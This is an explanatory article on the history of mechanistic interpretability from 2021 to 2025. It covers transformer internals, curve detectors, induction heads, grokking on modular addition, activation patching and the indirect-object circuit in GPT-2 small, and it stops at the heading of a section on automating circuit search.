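# The Rise of Mechanistic Interpretability, 2021 to 2025: From Small Circuits to Sparse Autoencoders and Circuit Tracing

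## What researchers look for inside a neural network, and where things stood in early 2021

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by working out what its internal parts compute. A neural network is a long series of simple arithmetic operations that turns an input, such as a photograph or a piece of text, into an output, such as a label or the next word. The constants in that arithmetic, called weights, number in the millions or billions. A training procedure adjusts them a little at a time until the outputs fit the training examples, so engineers neither choose the weights nor write the resulting program themselves. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, writes in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that when a model summarises a financial document, for example, nobody can say precisely why it picks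 certain words over others.

The field took shape between about 2018 and 2020, mostly at OpenAI and on models that classify images. From 2021, researchers worked mainly on language models.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all of today's language models are transformers, an architecture that is easiest to understand by following a piece of text through it. In *interpreting GPT* (2020), the blogger nostalgebraist gave OpenAI's GPT-2 a text that began "Sometimes, when people say plasma, they mean a state of matter. Other times ...". The obvious next word is "plasma" again.

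GPT-2 first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed list of 50,257. For each token it looks up a row in a table of weights called the embedding matrix. In the largest version of GPT-2, that row is a vector of 1,600 numbers. The model adds some information about the token's position in the text, and the vector then passes through 48 layers. Each layer takes in the vector, computes something from it and adds the result back. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream, and each token position has its own. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel, because it does no processing itself and all the layers communicate through it.

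A network's activations are the numbers it computes as it processes an input. They change with each input, whereas the weights stay fixed once training ends.

Each layer has two parts. One is a set of attention heads, which move information from earlier token positions to the current one. In the notation of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, slightly simplified, a head at position $i$ adds

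$$\sum_{j \le i} a_{i,j}\, x_j W_V W_O, \qquad a_i = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{x_i W_Q (X W_K)^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)$$

to the residual stream. Here $x_j$ is the vector at position $j$, $X$ stacks all the vectors up to position $i$, the four $W$ matrices are the head's own weights, and $d_k$ is a constant that keeps the scores in a sensible range. Softmax is a function that turns any list of scores into positive numbers that sum to one. The matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$ therefore settle which positions the head draws on, and $W_V$ and $W_O$ settle what it carries over from them. No other part of a transformer moves information between positions. Nothing about the word "say" taken alone points to "plasma", so heads must bring something over from the first sentence.

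The other part is the MLP layer (short for multilayer perceptron), which works on one position at a time:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = g(x W_{\text{in}})\, W_{\text{out}}$$

The first matrix turns the vector into a longer list of numbers, typically four times as long. The function $g$ then acts on each number separately; a common choice sets negative numbers to zero. The entries of the resulting list are the layer's neurons, and the second matrix turns them back into a vector that the layer adds to the residual stream.

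After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by an unembedding matrix. This gives one score for each of the 50,257 tokens. These scores are the logits, and softmax turns them into probabilities for the next token. Because every part only ever adds to the residual stream, the logits are a sum of contributions, leaving aside a rescaling step called layer normalisation:

$$\text{logits} = \Big(x_{\text{embedding}} + \sum \text{heads} + \sum \text{MLP layers}\Big) W_U$$

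So it makes sense to ask how much a particular head in, say, layer 30 raised the score of "plasma".

The "logit lens", introduced by nostalgebraist, applies the unembedding matrix after any layer, as though the network stopped there. On most of the texts in nostalgebraist's post, GPT-2 had a fair guess at the next token by its middle layers, but "plasma" became its top prediction only in the last few. nostalgebraist warned that the method shows only part of what is going on, and *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reported that it fails to give plausible predictions on other models, including BLOOM and GPT-Neo. Even where it works, it shows at which layer an answer appears but not how the model reached it.

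### Outside tests, important inputs and internal computation

Someone who wants to know why GPT-2 produces "plasma" could run more tests by writing a few hundred sentences with a repeated phrase, swapping in rarer words, and counting how often the model completes the pattern. Behavioural testing like this gives a good idea of what the model does, but it doesn't examine the network's internals, and two models with the same scores might work quite differently inside.

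Input attribution methods estimate which parts of the input mattered. In the simplest version, the researcher deletes one token, runs the model again and takes the drop in the probability of "plasma" as that token's importance. Other versions use the gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to a small change in each input. For images, the result is usually a saliency map, a picture with the important pixels highlighted. These methods can help to debug a model, but Ferrando and colleagues list serious problems with them. Popular ones turned out to be insensitive to changes in the model they were meant to explain, and different methods disagree about the same prediction. Even a perfect attribution would show only that the first "plasma" mattered, not how the model used it.

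Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain why a network's weights produce a given result, including which attention heads carry the information and what the MLP layers do with it. Chris Olah, then a researcher at OpenAI, coined the term to distinguish this work from saliency maps. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) quotes his account that, shortly before he left Google Brain, a senior colleague who had been put off by saliency maps told him all interpretability was "bullshit". Olah wanted a name that would persuade such people to take a second look. Elhage and colleagues later gave the first explicit definition, which compares the work to reverse engineering a compiled program into readable source code.

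The word has since drifted, and Saphra and Wiegreffe separate four uses of it:

- In the narrow technical sense, research is mechanistic if it finds the causal steps inside a network that lead from input to output. Behavioural tests fall outside this, and so does work that only correlates activations with kinds of input.
- In the broad technical sense, any description of a model's activations or weights qualifies.
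- In the narrow cultural sense, the word refers to a community, largely people who came to the subject through worries about AI safety, and to whatever that community produces.
- In the broad cultural sense, it covers all research on interpreting AI models, and language models above all. Many language researchers who had been doing such work for years came to accept the label.

The cultural uses of "mechanistic" lead to inconsistent labels. In activation patching, a researcher replaces an internal activation with one from another input to see whether it causes the output. In his popular 2022 guide to the field, Neel Nanda counted this technique as mechanistic, but not the paper he credited for it. Some later writers have tried to tighten the term again. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, tie it to translating a network's inner computations into algorithms that people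 can understand, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi require explanations to be causal and falsifiable. Both definitions are close to what Olah had in mind in 2020.

### The Circuits thread

The work behind the new name was the Circuits thread, a series of short articles that the online journal Distill published from March 2020 until the spring of 2021. Its contributors proposed trying to understand each of the roughly 10,000 neurons in InceptionV1, an older image classifier, and the connections between them.

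The opening essay, by Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), *Zoom In*, made three claims and called them speculative. The first is that features are the basic units of a neural network. A feature, in their definition, is a function that takes the input and returns a single number, and inside a network it corresponds to a direction. That means a weighted sum of the activations in one layer,

$$f(x) = \sum_k v_k\, a_k(x),$$

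where $a_k$ is the activation of neuron $k$ and the numbers $v_k$ fix the direction. A single neuron is the special case in which one $v_k$ is 1 and the rest are 0. A feature is meaningful if it responds to something people can put into words, such as a curve or a floppy ear.

The second claim is that weights connect features into circuits, which are pieces of the network with features as nodes and the weights between them as edges. Olah and colleagues often studied circuits of fewer than a dozen features. Later work on language models uses "circuit" more broadly, for any set of connected parts, including attention heads, that together carry out one behaviour. The third claim, universality, is that similar features and circuits form in different models. If it is true, researchers can build up something like a periodic table of features instead of starting afresh with every model. Olah and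 colleagues had found curve detectors in four different image architectures, but they admitted that their evidence for universality was anecdotal.

Curve detectors were the test case for whether individual neurons respond to recognisable features. In one early layer of InceptionV1, ten neurons respond to curved lines, each to curves at a particular orientation. Many researchers at the time doubted that neurons were so specific, and suspected that an apparent curve detector might really respond to some texture that accompanies curves. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) tested this in several ways in *Curve Detectors*. They generated images by optimisation to excite each neuron as much as possible, and the images showed curves. They rotated photographs, and as one neuron stopped firing, the next in the family started. They drew artificial curves, some of which pushed a neuron up to 24 standard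 deviations above its average activation. Cammarata also sorted more than 800 images by hand, without seeing the activations, and compared his labels with how strongly one neuron fired. When it fired strongly, the image nearly always contained a curve.

That neuron was active in 11 per cent of cases, usually only weakly, and many of the images that activated it weakly had no obvious curve. Curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55 per cent of the neuron's average output. Cammarata and colleagues attributed the rest to labelling errors and noisy images. This is plausible, since some of the "unrelated" images contained faint curves that the labeller had missed, but the evidence does not rule out a rarer second role for the neuron.

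The weights provide stronger evidence. Each curve detector receives input from simpler curve detectors in the layer before, through a small grid of weights. Where the earlier detector has a similar orientation, the grid shows a curve of positive weights, and where it has the opposite orientation, the weights are negative. The neuron therefore adds up short pieces of curve that lie along the right arc and subtracts those that go the wrong way. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) tested this reading in *Curve Circuits* by setting the weights of an untrained network by hand, according to the algorithm they thought they had found. The hand-set neurons responded to curves of many sizes and orientations in roughly the same way as the trained ones. In a 2020 conference talk, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah described a further check, of a kind that saliency maps do not allow because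 they make no such predictions. After the team removed the detector for right-facing heads and necks from a circuit for animal heads, the model misclassified animals that faced right.

Cammarata and colleagues expected to spend a week on the curve family of neurons but spent months. They argued, though, that the basics of a neuron family are usually clear at a glance. Olah said in his talk that the team understood about 3,000 of the 10,000 neurons "quite well", including most of the early layers. He also acknowledged that some networks, such as those that play Atari games, seem largely not to learn meaningful features.

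A worse problem was that many neurons in InceptionV1 respond to several unrelated things. Olah and colleagues called these neurons polysemantic. One responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and they found no shared visual property that would explain this. Polysemantic neurons make weights hard to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the single weight between them covers 25 possible connections, and nobody can tell from the weight alone which of them matter. The team saw the mixing happen in one place, where a layer with a clean car detector fed into a layer that spread the car signal over neurons that mainly detected dogs. They named this arrangement superposition and suspected that it saved neurons. Even the curve detectors, the best-studied family, had gaps in their range of orientations. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*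 (2024) later filled some of these gaps with features that no single neuron represents.

### Language models in early 2021

Researchers in natural language processing had meanwhile been looking inside language models since at least 2016, as Saphra and Wiegreffe recount. One of their main tools was the probe, a simple classifier trained to read a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a model's activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but critics soon pointed out that it reveals little about whether the model uses it. Without proper baselines, some probes also appeared to extract more from random vectors than from trained ones. Researchers also studied attention maps, which show how much weight each head gives to each earlier word. In 2019 some studies found heads that track grammatical relations, while others questioned whether attention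 weights explain a model's output at all. Other work tied single neurons to sentiment or syntax, and often confirmed the link by intervening on the neuron. By 2020 the main conference in the field had a track for this kind of work. Language researchers mostly had not tried to read an algorithm out of the weights, connection by connection, as the Circuits team had with curves.

Olah, Amodei and others left OpenAI to found Anthropic, and in 2021 they set out to apply the Circuits approach to language models. There were good reasons to doubt that it would work. InceptionV1 has no attention heads, so nobody had a method for reading them. Rotating the whole residual stream and adjusting every matrix that reads from or writes to it would leave the model's behaviour unchanged, so there is no reason to expect any one of its 1,600 numbers to mean something by itself. MLP neurons avoid this problem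 because the function $g$ acts on each of them separately, but in language models they were proving harder to understand than the heads. The models were also large. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, has 96 layers, and ten neurons in a much smaller image model had taken months to understand. In December 2021 Elhage and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet attempted anything comparable to the Circuits thread for language models, and it was an open question whether a language model's weights could be understood at all.

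## Small transformers taken apart by hand, 2021 to 2022

Elhage and colleagues began by training transformers far simpler than any in practical use, with zero, one or two attention layers and no MLP layers. MLP layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's weights, and the team called their absence a major weakness of the work. The only MLP neurons they had made much progress in understanding were about 5 per cent of the way through a model, and these often responded to clusters of short phrases with similar meanings. Removing the MLP layers also makes the mathematics much simpler, because everything left in the model, apart from the softmax that sets the attention weights, is addition and multiplication by fixed matrices.

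### Splitting the output into paths

A transformer with no layers just looks up the current token's embedding in the embedding matrix $W_E$ and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$. Let $t_i$ be the row vector with a 1 for the token at position $i$ and a 0 for every other token in the vocabulary. The logits are then $t_i W_E W_U$. No information moves between positions, so the model can at best learn how often one token follows another, for example that "Obama" often follows "Barack".

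One attention layer, usually of 12 heads, adds the heads' outputs to the residual stream before the unembedding. Elhage and colleagues multiplied out the brackets, a step they called path expansion. In the notation used above, and leaving aside layer normalisation and information about position, it gives

$$\text{logits}_i = t_i W_E W_U + \sum_h \sum_{j \le i} a^h_{i,j}\; t_j W_E W_V^h W_O^h W_U$$

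Each term is a route from an input token to the output. The first is the direct path, the same table of token pairs as before, which now has to cover only what the heads miss. For each head $h$ and each position $j$ up to the current one, the second multiplies the attention weight $a^h_{i,j}$ by the effect of the token at $j$ on the logits.

The attention weights also come from the tokens:

$$a^h_i = \text{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{t_i \left[W_E W_Q^h (W_K^h)^\top W_E^\top\right] t_j^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)$$

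A head in a one-layer model therefore comes down to two large tables, each with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. The QK circuit, in square brackets here, scores every pairing of a current token with an earlier one, which determines where the head attends. The OV circuit, $W_E W_V^h W_O^h W_U$, gives the effect of each earlier token on every possible next token if the head attends to it. The two circuits are separate, which can be seen by recording a model's attention weights and holding them fixed while running it again. The logits are then a linear function of the tokens. Circuit tracing reused this technique in 2025.

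Together, the two tables show patterns of three tokens with a gap after the first, which the team called skip-trigrams. In "keep … in mind", the QK circuit makes "in" attend back to "keep", and the OV circuit makes "keep" raise the score of "mind". The tables also exposed a kind of bug, in which a head that handles both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because the OV table has no entry for the current token.

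Most heads in the one-layer model copied, meaning they made a token they attended to more likely to come next, though only where it was already a plausible continuation. Elhage and colleagues measured copying by computing the eigenvalues of each head's OV circuit. A positive eigenvalue corresponds, roughly, to a group of tokens that raise one another's scores, and by this measure 10 of the 12 heads were clearly copying. They acknowledged that the measure can mislead, because a matrix with only positive eigenvalues may still cause some tokens to lower their own scores.

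Whether this amounts to understanding the model depends on what one wants from an explanation. No algorithm is left unexplained, but with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, a single OV table has some 2.5 billion entries. The team compared this to understanding a giant linear regression, where every coefficient has a meaning but nobody can hold them all in mind.

### The induction head

In a two-layer model, second-layer heads can read what first-layer heads wrote to the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues called this Q-, K- or V-composition, depending on whether the second-layer head uses what it reads in its queries, keys or values. Q- and K-composition change where the second head attends, while V-composition changes what it moves. Removing every V-composition path from the model they analyzed barely affected its predictions. K-composition mattered a great deal because it made induction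 heads possible.

An induction head completes a sequence of the form A B … A with B. In the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the name "Dursleys" keeps coming back, and the model cuts it into several tokens, ending in "urs" and "leys". When "urs" (A) turns up again, the model should predict "leys" (B). It gets there in three steps:

1. In the first layer, a previous-token head at each position attends to the position just before it and copies information about that token. The residual stream at B now holds both B itself and, along other directions, the information that A came before it.
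2. In the second layer, the induction head at the later A forms its query from A. Its keys come from what the previous-token head wrote, so the key at each position describes the token before that position. The best match is the position of B.
3. The induction head's OV circuit copies, so attending to B raises the logit of B.

The second step is the one that needs two heads. Writing $p$ for the previous-token head, the part of the induction head's attention score that does the matching is

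$$t_i \left[W_E W_Q W_K^\top (W_V^p W_O^p)^\top W_E^\top\right] t_{j-1}^\top$$

The head attends to position $j$ but compares the current token with the token at $j-1$. If the matrix in brackets has large diagonal values, the score is high whenever the two tokens are the same. An ordinary one-layer model cannot do this in general because, as *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) points out, B and the second A share no information until a first layer has carried some across.

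Since the matching works on whatever tokens are present, the circuit should also handle text without normal statistics. Elhage and colleagues gave the model random tokens repeated three times, and the heads still attended to the right places. If the circuit works this way, the matching and copying matrices should also have mostly positive eigenvalues, and every induction head scored very high on both measures. The team later found a bug in the software behind their diagram of which heads compose. The corrected diagram showed that two of the induction heads also rely on a head that attends to the last several tokens, so real circuits can be more complicated than the minimal three-step version above.

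### Do induction heads explain in-context learning?

In-context learning is a language model's ability to use earlier text in its input to do better on later text, with no change to its weights. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) proposed that induction heads might be responsible for most in-context learning in large models. They included looser versions of these heads, which match similar tokens instead of identical ones. They described their evidence as preliminary and indirect.

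Their measure was the loss on the 50th token of a text minus the loss on the 500th, averaged over many texts. A model's loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct token, so lower is better. Models with MLP layers were too complicated to understand from their weights, so the researchers identified induction heads by behaviour. On a random sequence that repeats, the head had to attend to the token that followed the earlier copy of the current token, and raise that token's logit.

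They analysed 34 transformers at many points in training, including small models with one to six layers, with or without MLP layers, and six full-scale models with 13 million to 13 billion parameters. In every ordinary model with more than one layer, the score jumped early in training, at around 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, from less than 0.15 nats (the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural) to about 0.4, and stayed there. A gap of 0.4 means the model gives the correct 500th token roughly one and a half times the probability it gives the 50th. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the loss curve had a visible bump. In the *Harry Potter* paragraph, the models got better at predicting "leys" and worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Mrs" had come before "Dursley" both times so far. One-layer models, which cannot form induction heads, showed no jump.

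Induction heads and in-context learning could appear together because of a common cause, so Olsson and colleagues also ran interventions. They changed the architecture so that each head's key at position $j$ was a learned mixture of the keys at $j$ and $j-1$, which gives a head the shifted key without help from an earlier layer. One-layer models then acquired in-context learning, and two-layer models acquired it sooner. They also removed heads one at a time from the small trained models and found that, in those without MLP layers, almost all the in-context learning came from induction heads.

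The evidence was weaker for large models. Olsson and colleagues did not run these removal experiments on the full-scale models, and they had only about 15 snapshots of each from training, so a coincidence in timing means less. In models with MLP layers, in-context learning can also come from interactions between heads and neurons, so removing a head no longer cleanly measures its contribution. They also noted that the jump may instead mark the point where models first learn to compose layers, which would produce induction heads and other useful mechanisms at the same time. They did find induction heads doing more than copying in large models. In the 13-billion-parameter model, one head that passed the induction test also attended from words in a French or German sentence to the matching place in its English original. Another attended to earlier lines with the same pattern, such as a month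 followed by a fruit, and gave about 65 per cent of its attention to the right ones. These examples do not show how much of a large model's in-context learning induction heads account for.

### Later tests of the claim

Many people use "in-context learning" more narrowly, to mean continuing a task from a few examples in the prompt, such as "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:". Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, tested this few-shot learning in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They compared induction heads with function vector heads, which *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) had described as carrying a compact representation of the task. To find function vector heads, they shuffled the answers in a prompt, replaced one head's output with its average from intact prompts (a form of activation patching),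 and measured how much this helped the model recover the right answer.

Induction heads and function vector heads hardly overlapped, but function vector heads tended to have high induction scores, around the 90th to 95th percentile. An experiment that removes induction heads therefore also removes some function vector heads. When Yin and Steinhardt left the top function vector heads in place, removing induction heads from models with over a billion parameters lowered few-shot accuracy about as much as removing random heads. Removing function vector heads lowered it sharply. On the loss measure that Olsson and colleagues used, removing induction heads did more damage than removing function vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, though the difference shrank as models grew. The 2022 result was therefore mostly sound for that loss measure, but the measure turned out to be a poor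 guide to few-shot learning.

Yin and Steinhardt also found that many function vector heads begin as induction heads early in training, and never the other way round. They speculated that induction helps the later mechanism to develop. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested this directly by training a one-billion-parameter model while ignoring its errors on every token that an induction head could have predicted, which made up 31.7 per cent of the training data. The model was much worse at repeating random sequences, with accuracy 66 per cent below that of a normally trained model, and the jump in the loss measure did not occur. Yet on 34 tasks whose answers could not simply be copied from the prompt's pattern, it did about as well, scoring 19.5 per cent against the normal model's 20.6. When the examples never contained the answer, it did better,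 with 22.1 per cent against 15.1. This is strong evidence that few-shot learning does not require induction heads to form suddenly. It does not fully settle whether they help, since the altered model still developed some weaker induction heads and the main results come from a single training run.

Nobody has seriously challenged the link between induction heads and copying. In *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026), ordinary models with 1.7 billion parameters developed 13 to 15 induction heads, while models with a built-in copying mechanism developed only four. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), removing all the induction heads reduced two small models to chance accuracy on artificial sequences. The evidence for single heads is weaker. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) found strong induction heads in all eight small models it covered,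 but removing the top one clearly hurt copying in only three, and removing the MLP layer beside it did comparable or greater harm. The heads' importance also changes during training. In *From Copying to Composition* (2026), the heads that favoured copied answers in OLMo-2-7B had their largest effect 9 billion tokens into training and contributed very little by 336 billion.

### Modular addition and grokking

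Research on attention-only models had not shown whether anyone could work out how a transformer with an MLP layer computes its answers. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, did this for a one-layer transformer with four heads and 512 neurons, trained only to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and return the remainder after dividing by 113. They chose this task to study a puzzle called grokking. Trained on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs, the network soon got all of those right while failing on the rest. After around 10,000 further passes through the data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100 per cent.

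The network treats addition as rotation. It places each number on a circle, adds the two angles, and checks which answer lies at the resulting angle. With a modulus of 7, which is small enough to work by hand, each step around the circle is 360°/7, or about 51.4°. The numbers 5 and 4 are at 257.1° and 205.7°. These angles add up to 462.9°, which is one full turn plus 102.9°. The remaining 102.9° is two steps, so the answer is 2.

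A network has no operation for adding angles, but it can represent a number $a$ by $\cos(wa)$ and $\sin(wa)$ and use a school identity:

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

For 5 and 4 this gives $(-0.22)(-0.90) - (-0.97)(-0.43) \approx -0.22$, the cosine of 102.9°. A matching identity gives the sine. The embedding matrix supplies the sines and cosines of $a$ and $b$, and the attention and MLP layers form the products. The output weights apply another identity to give each candidate answer $c$ a score of $\cos(w(a+b-c))$, which reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is correct.

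The network does this for several frequencies at once, going round the circle in steps of $k$ times $w$, and adds the scores. For 5 + 4 with a modulus of 7:

| Candidate $c$ | Score, $k=1$ | Score, $k=2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
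| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

The second frequency widens the gap between the right answer and the best wrong answers from 0.38 to 1.60. Widening the gap matters far more with a modulus of 113, because under any single frequency the best wrong answer scores 0.998. The trained network used five frequencies, $k$ = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

Nanda and colleagues checked this account against the weights and then by intervention. The matrix from neurons to logits was almost exactly a combination of ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a formula built from one frequency explained over 85 per cent of the neuron's variance. When the team deleted everything in the logits except the five frequencies, the loss fell by 70 per cent, so the deleted part was slightly harmful noise. When they removed the ten directions from the neurons' output, the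 network did worse than uniform guessing. Few interpretability results before or since have produced an explanation that can replace the network's own computation and perform better than the original.

Because the team knew the algorithm, they could follow it through training. They measured how well the network did with only the five frequencies, and how well it did on its training pairs without them. For the first 1,400 epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training data), it memorised the pairs and made no use of the five frequencies. From 1,400 to 9,400, the rotation algorithm gradually formed, but accuracy on unseen pairs barely changed. Between 9,400 and 14,000, the network lost its memorised answers and accuracy on unseen pairs jumped. Weight decay, a training rule that pushes all weights towards zero, probably drove the change, because the rotation algorithm needs smaller weights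 than memorisation does. The networks did not grok without weight decay or some similar pressure. The delay disappeared when the team supplied enough training data. Grokking in this network was therefore the visible end of a gradual change, though the team could not use their measures to predict when the jump would come.

Later researchers, who renamed the algorithm the "Clock", found that changing the training settings can lead a network to a qualitatively different mechanism, which complicates the idea that there is one natural solution. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) recounts these differences but argues that the networks share an algorithm at a more abstract level. For two-layer networks without attention, *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) gives a theory of how the frequencies arise from random starting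 weights and why generalisation comes late.

Nanda and colleagues acknowledged that their analysis took a great deal of manual effort and that their progress measures work only for small networks on this one task. Larger models use larger circuits, and many more of them, to solve much harder problems.

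## Circuits for single behaviours in trained language models, 2022 to 2023

The modular addition network did only one thing, so Nanda and colleagues could try to explain all of it. GPT-2 small, the smallest version of GPT-2, has 117 million parameters and 144 attention heads, and it does too many things to describe as a single algorithm. From 2022, researchers who studied trained language models mostly picked one narrow behaviour, looked for the heads and MLP layers that produce it, and tried to work out what each one contributes.

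### Activation patching and path patching

Activation patching was their main way of finding the relevant parts without reading every weight. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, explains it with the sentence "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", which GPT-2 small completes with "Mary". The researcher writes a second prompt that differs in one detail, "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave the bag to", where the answer is "John". The measure is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". The experiment then has four steps:

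1. In the clean run, the model processes the first prompt and the researcher saves every activation.
2. In the corrupted run, the model processes the second prompt. The logit difference now favours "John".
3. In the patched run, the model processes the second prompt again, but at one chosen place, such as the residual stream at one word before layer 5, the researcher overwrites the activation with the one saved from the clean run. Everything after that point runs as usual.
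4. The researcher measures how far the logit difference has moved back towards its clean value.

Repeating this for every layer and word shows which patches restore "Mary". In the early layers, only a patch at the second mention of the subject does. Around layers 7 and 8, the effect moves to the last word, "to", so something in those layers must carry the information from the subject to the final word.

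The map covers only what differs between the two prompts. Both call for a name, so the parts of the model that recognise this don't appear on it. Patching clean activations into the corrupted run shows which ones are enough to restore the answer, whereas patching corrupted activations into the clean run shows which ones the model can't do without. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) note in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that "causal tracing" and "interchange intervention" refer to the same technique.

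Patching a head changes the input of every later component that reads from the residual stream, so the measured effect combines many paths. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced path patching to test one connection at a time. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether head A matters because of what it adds to head B's query. The researcher records all activations on the original prompt and on an altered one, then reruns the original prompt with A's output taken from the altered prompt and every other head frozen at its original output. This run produces the query B would have if A were the only head whose output changed. In a final run on the original prompt, the researcher gives B that query, lets the rest of the model respond normally, and measures the logit difference. A large drop means the connection matters. MLP layers are not frozen, so a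 "direct" connection between heads includes any paths through them.

### The indirect-object circuit

Wang and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research used path patching to explain how GPT-2 small completes sentences like Nanda's, a task they called indirect object identification. They generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 of these sentences, the model gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3 per cent of the time. The average logit difference between the two names was 3.56, and the average probability of the right name was 49 per cent. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of about 80 per cent, presumably because it uses a stricter measure than comparing two names.

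"Interpretability in the Wild" (Wang et al., 2022) describes a circuit of 26 attention heads, in seven classes, in GPT-2 small. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the right answer is "Mary", the name that appears only once. At "went", previous-token heads record that the word before was "John". At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John", and induction heads attend to "went", the word after it. Both groups write a signal that the name has occurred before, and where. At the final "to", S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) attend to the second "John" and pass this signal into the queries of the name mover heads. This reduces the name movers' attention to "John", so they attend mostly to "Mary" and copy it to the output. Two negative name movers lower the score of "Mary".

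| Class | Heads (layer.head, counted from 0) | Attends from | Attends to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | first "John" |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | second "John" | first "John" |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | second "John" | "went" |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | "to" | second "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | "to" | "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | "to" | "Mary" |
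| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | "to" | varies |

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the logits to find the heads. Their altered prompts, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for", contained three unrelated names and so had no right answer. They used path patching to find the heads with the largest direct effect on the logits, then checked what those heads do. When they passed a name through a name mover's output weights, that name was among the top five predictions over 95 per cent of the time, compared with under 20 per cent for an average head.

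They also asked what the S-inhibition heads pass on. It could be the name to avoid ("John") or the place to avoid (the second name in the sentence). They built sentences in which one signal was right and the other wrong, and patched the heads' outputs from these into normal runs. The results fitted a simple sum:

$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\,P + 0.99\,T$$

Here $P$ is 1 if the position signal is correct and −1 if it is reversed, and $T$ is 1, 0 or −1 depending on whether the name signal is correct, random or reversed. The position signal therefore affects the logit difference more than twice as much as the name signal. With both signals reversed, the logit difference was −3.16, so the model favoured "John" nearly as strongly as it normally favours "Mary".

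### Three tests of the circuit

To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues knocked out every head outside it by replacing the head's output with its average over the three-name sentences. This removes information about particular names but keeps whatever is common to all such sentences. Let $F$ be the average logit difference, $M$ the full model and $C$ the circuit.

Faithfulness measures how closely the circuit's performance on the task matches the model's, so a faithful circuit has a small $|F(M) - F(C)|$. The difference was 0.46 and the full model scored 3.56, so the circuit recovered 87 per cent of the model's performance.

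A faithful circuit can still be incomplete. If a model has two identical routes to the answer, a circuit with only one of them will match the model perfectly. Completeness requires that the two still behave alike after the same set of heads $K$ is removed from both, so that $|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$ is small for every $K$. Twenty-six heads have about 67 million subsets, too many to check, so the team sampled them. Removing random sets or whole classes of heads gave small gaps. A search for sets with large gaps found a gap of 3.09, almost as large as the model's full logit difference. The sets it found mixed heads from several classes, and the team could not identify what the circuit was missing.

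Minimality requires that every head in the circuit makes a difference in at least one setting. Removing head 7.9 after the other three S-inhibition heads lowered the logit difference from 0.92 to 0.24. The weakest heads in the circuit, two of the backup name movers, each changed it by about 1 per cent of the full model's 3.56.

The team also tried a smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads. It was more faithful than the full circuit, with a logit difference within 0.1 of the model's, and a search for gaps found about equally large ones in both circuits. Only the tests that removed heads at random or class by class showed that the smaller circuit was less complete.

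The circuit led to a correct prediction. If the model relies on detecting the repeated name, repeating both names should cause errors. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence about the other person, such as "Mary had a good day", before the one in which John hands something over, GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name 23.4 per cent of the time, against 0.7 per cent normally. Mentioning "John" again instead gave an error rate of 0.4 per cent, so the extra sentence alone did not cause the errors. They conceded that someone could have found these examples without the circuit. They also left the MLP layers almost entirely unexplained, although knocking out all the layers after the first together turned the logit difference negative.

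### Automating the search

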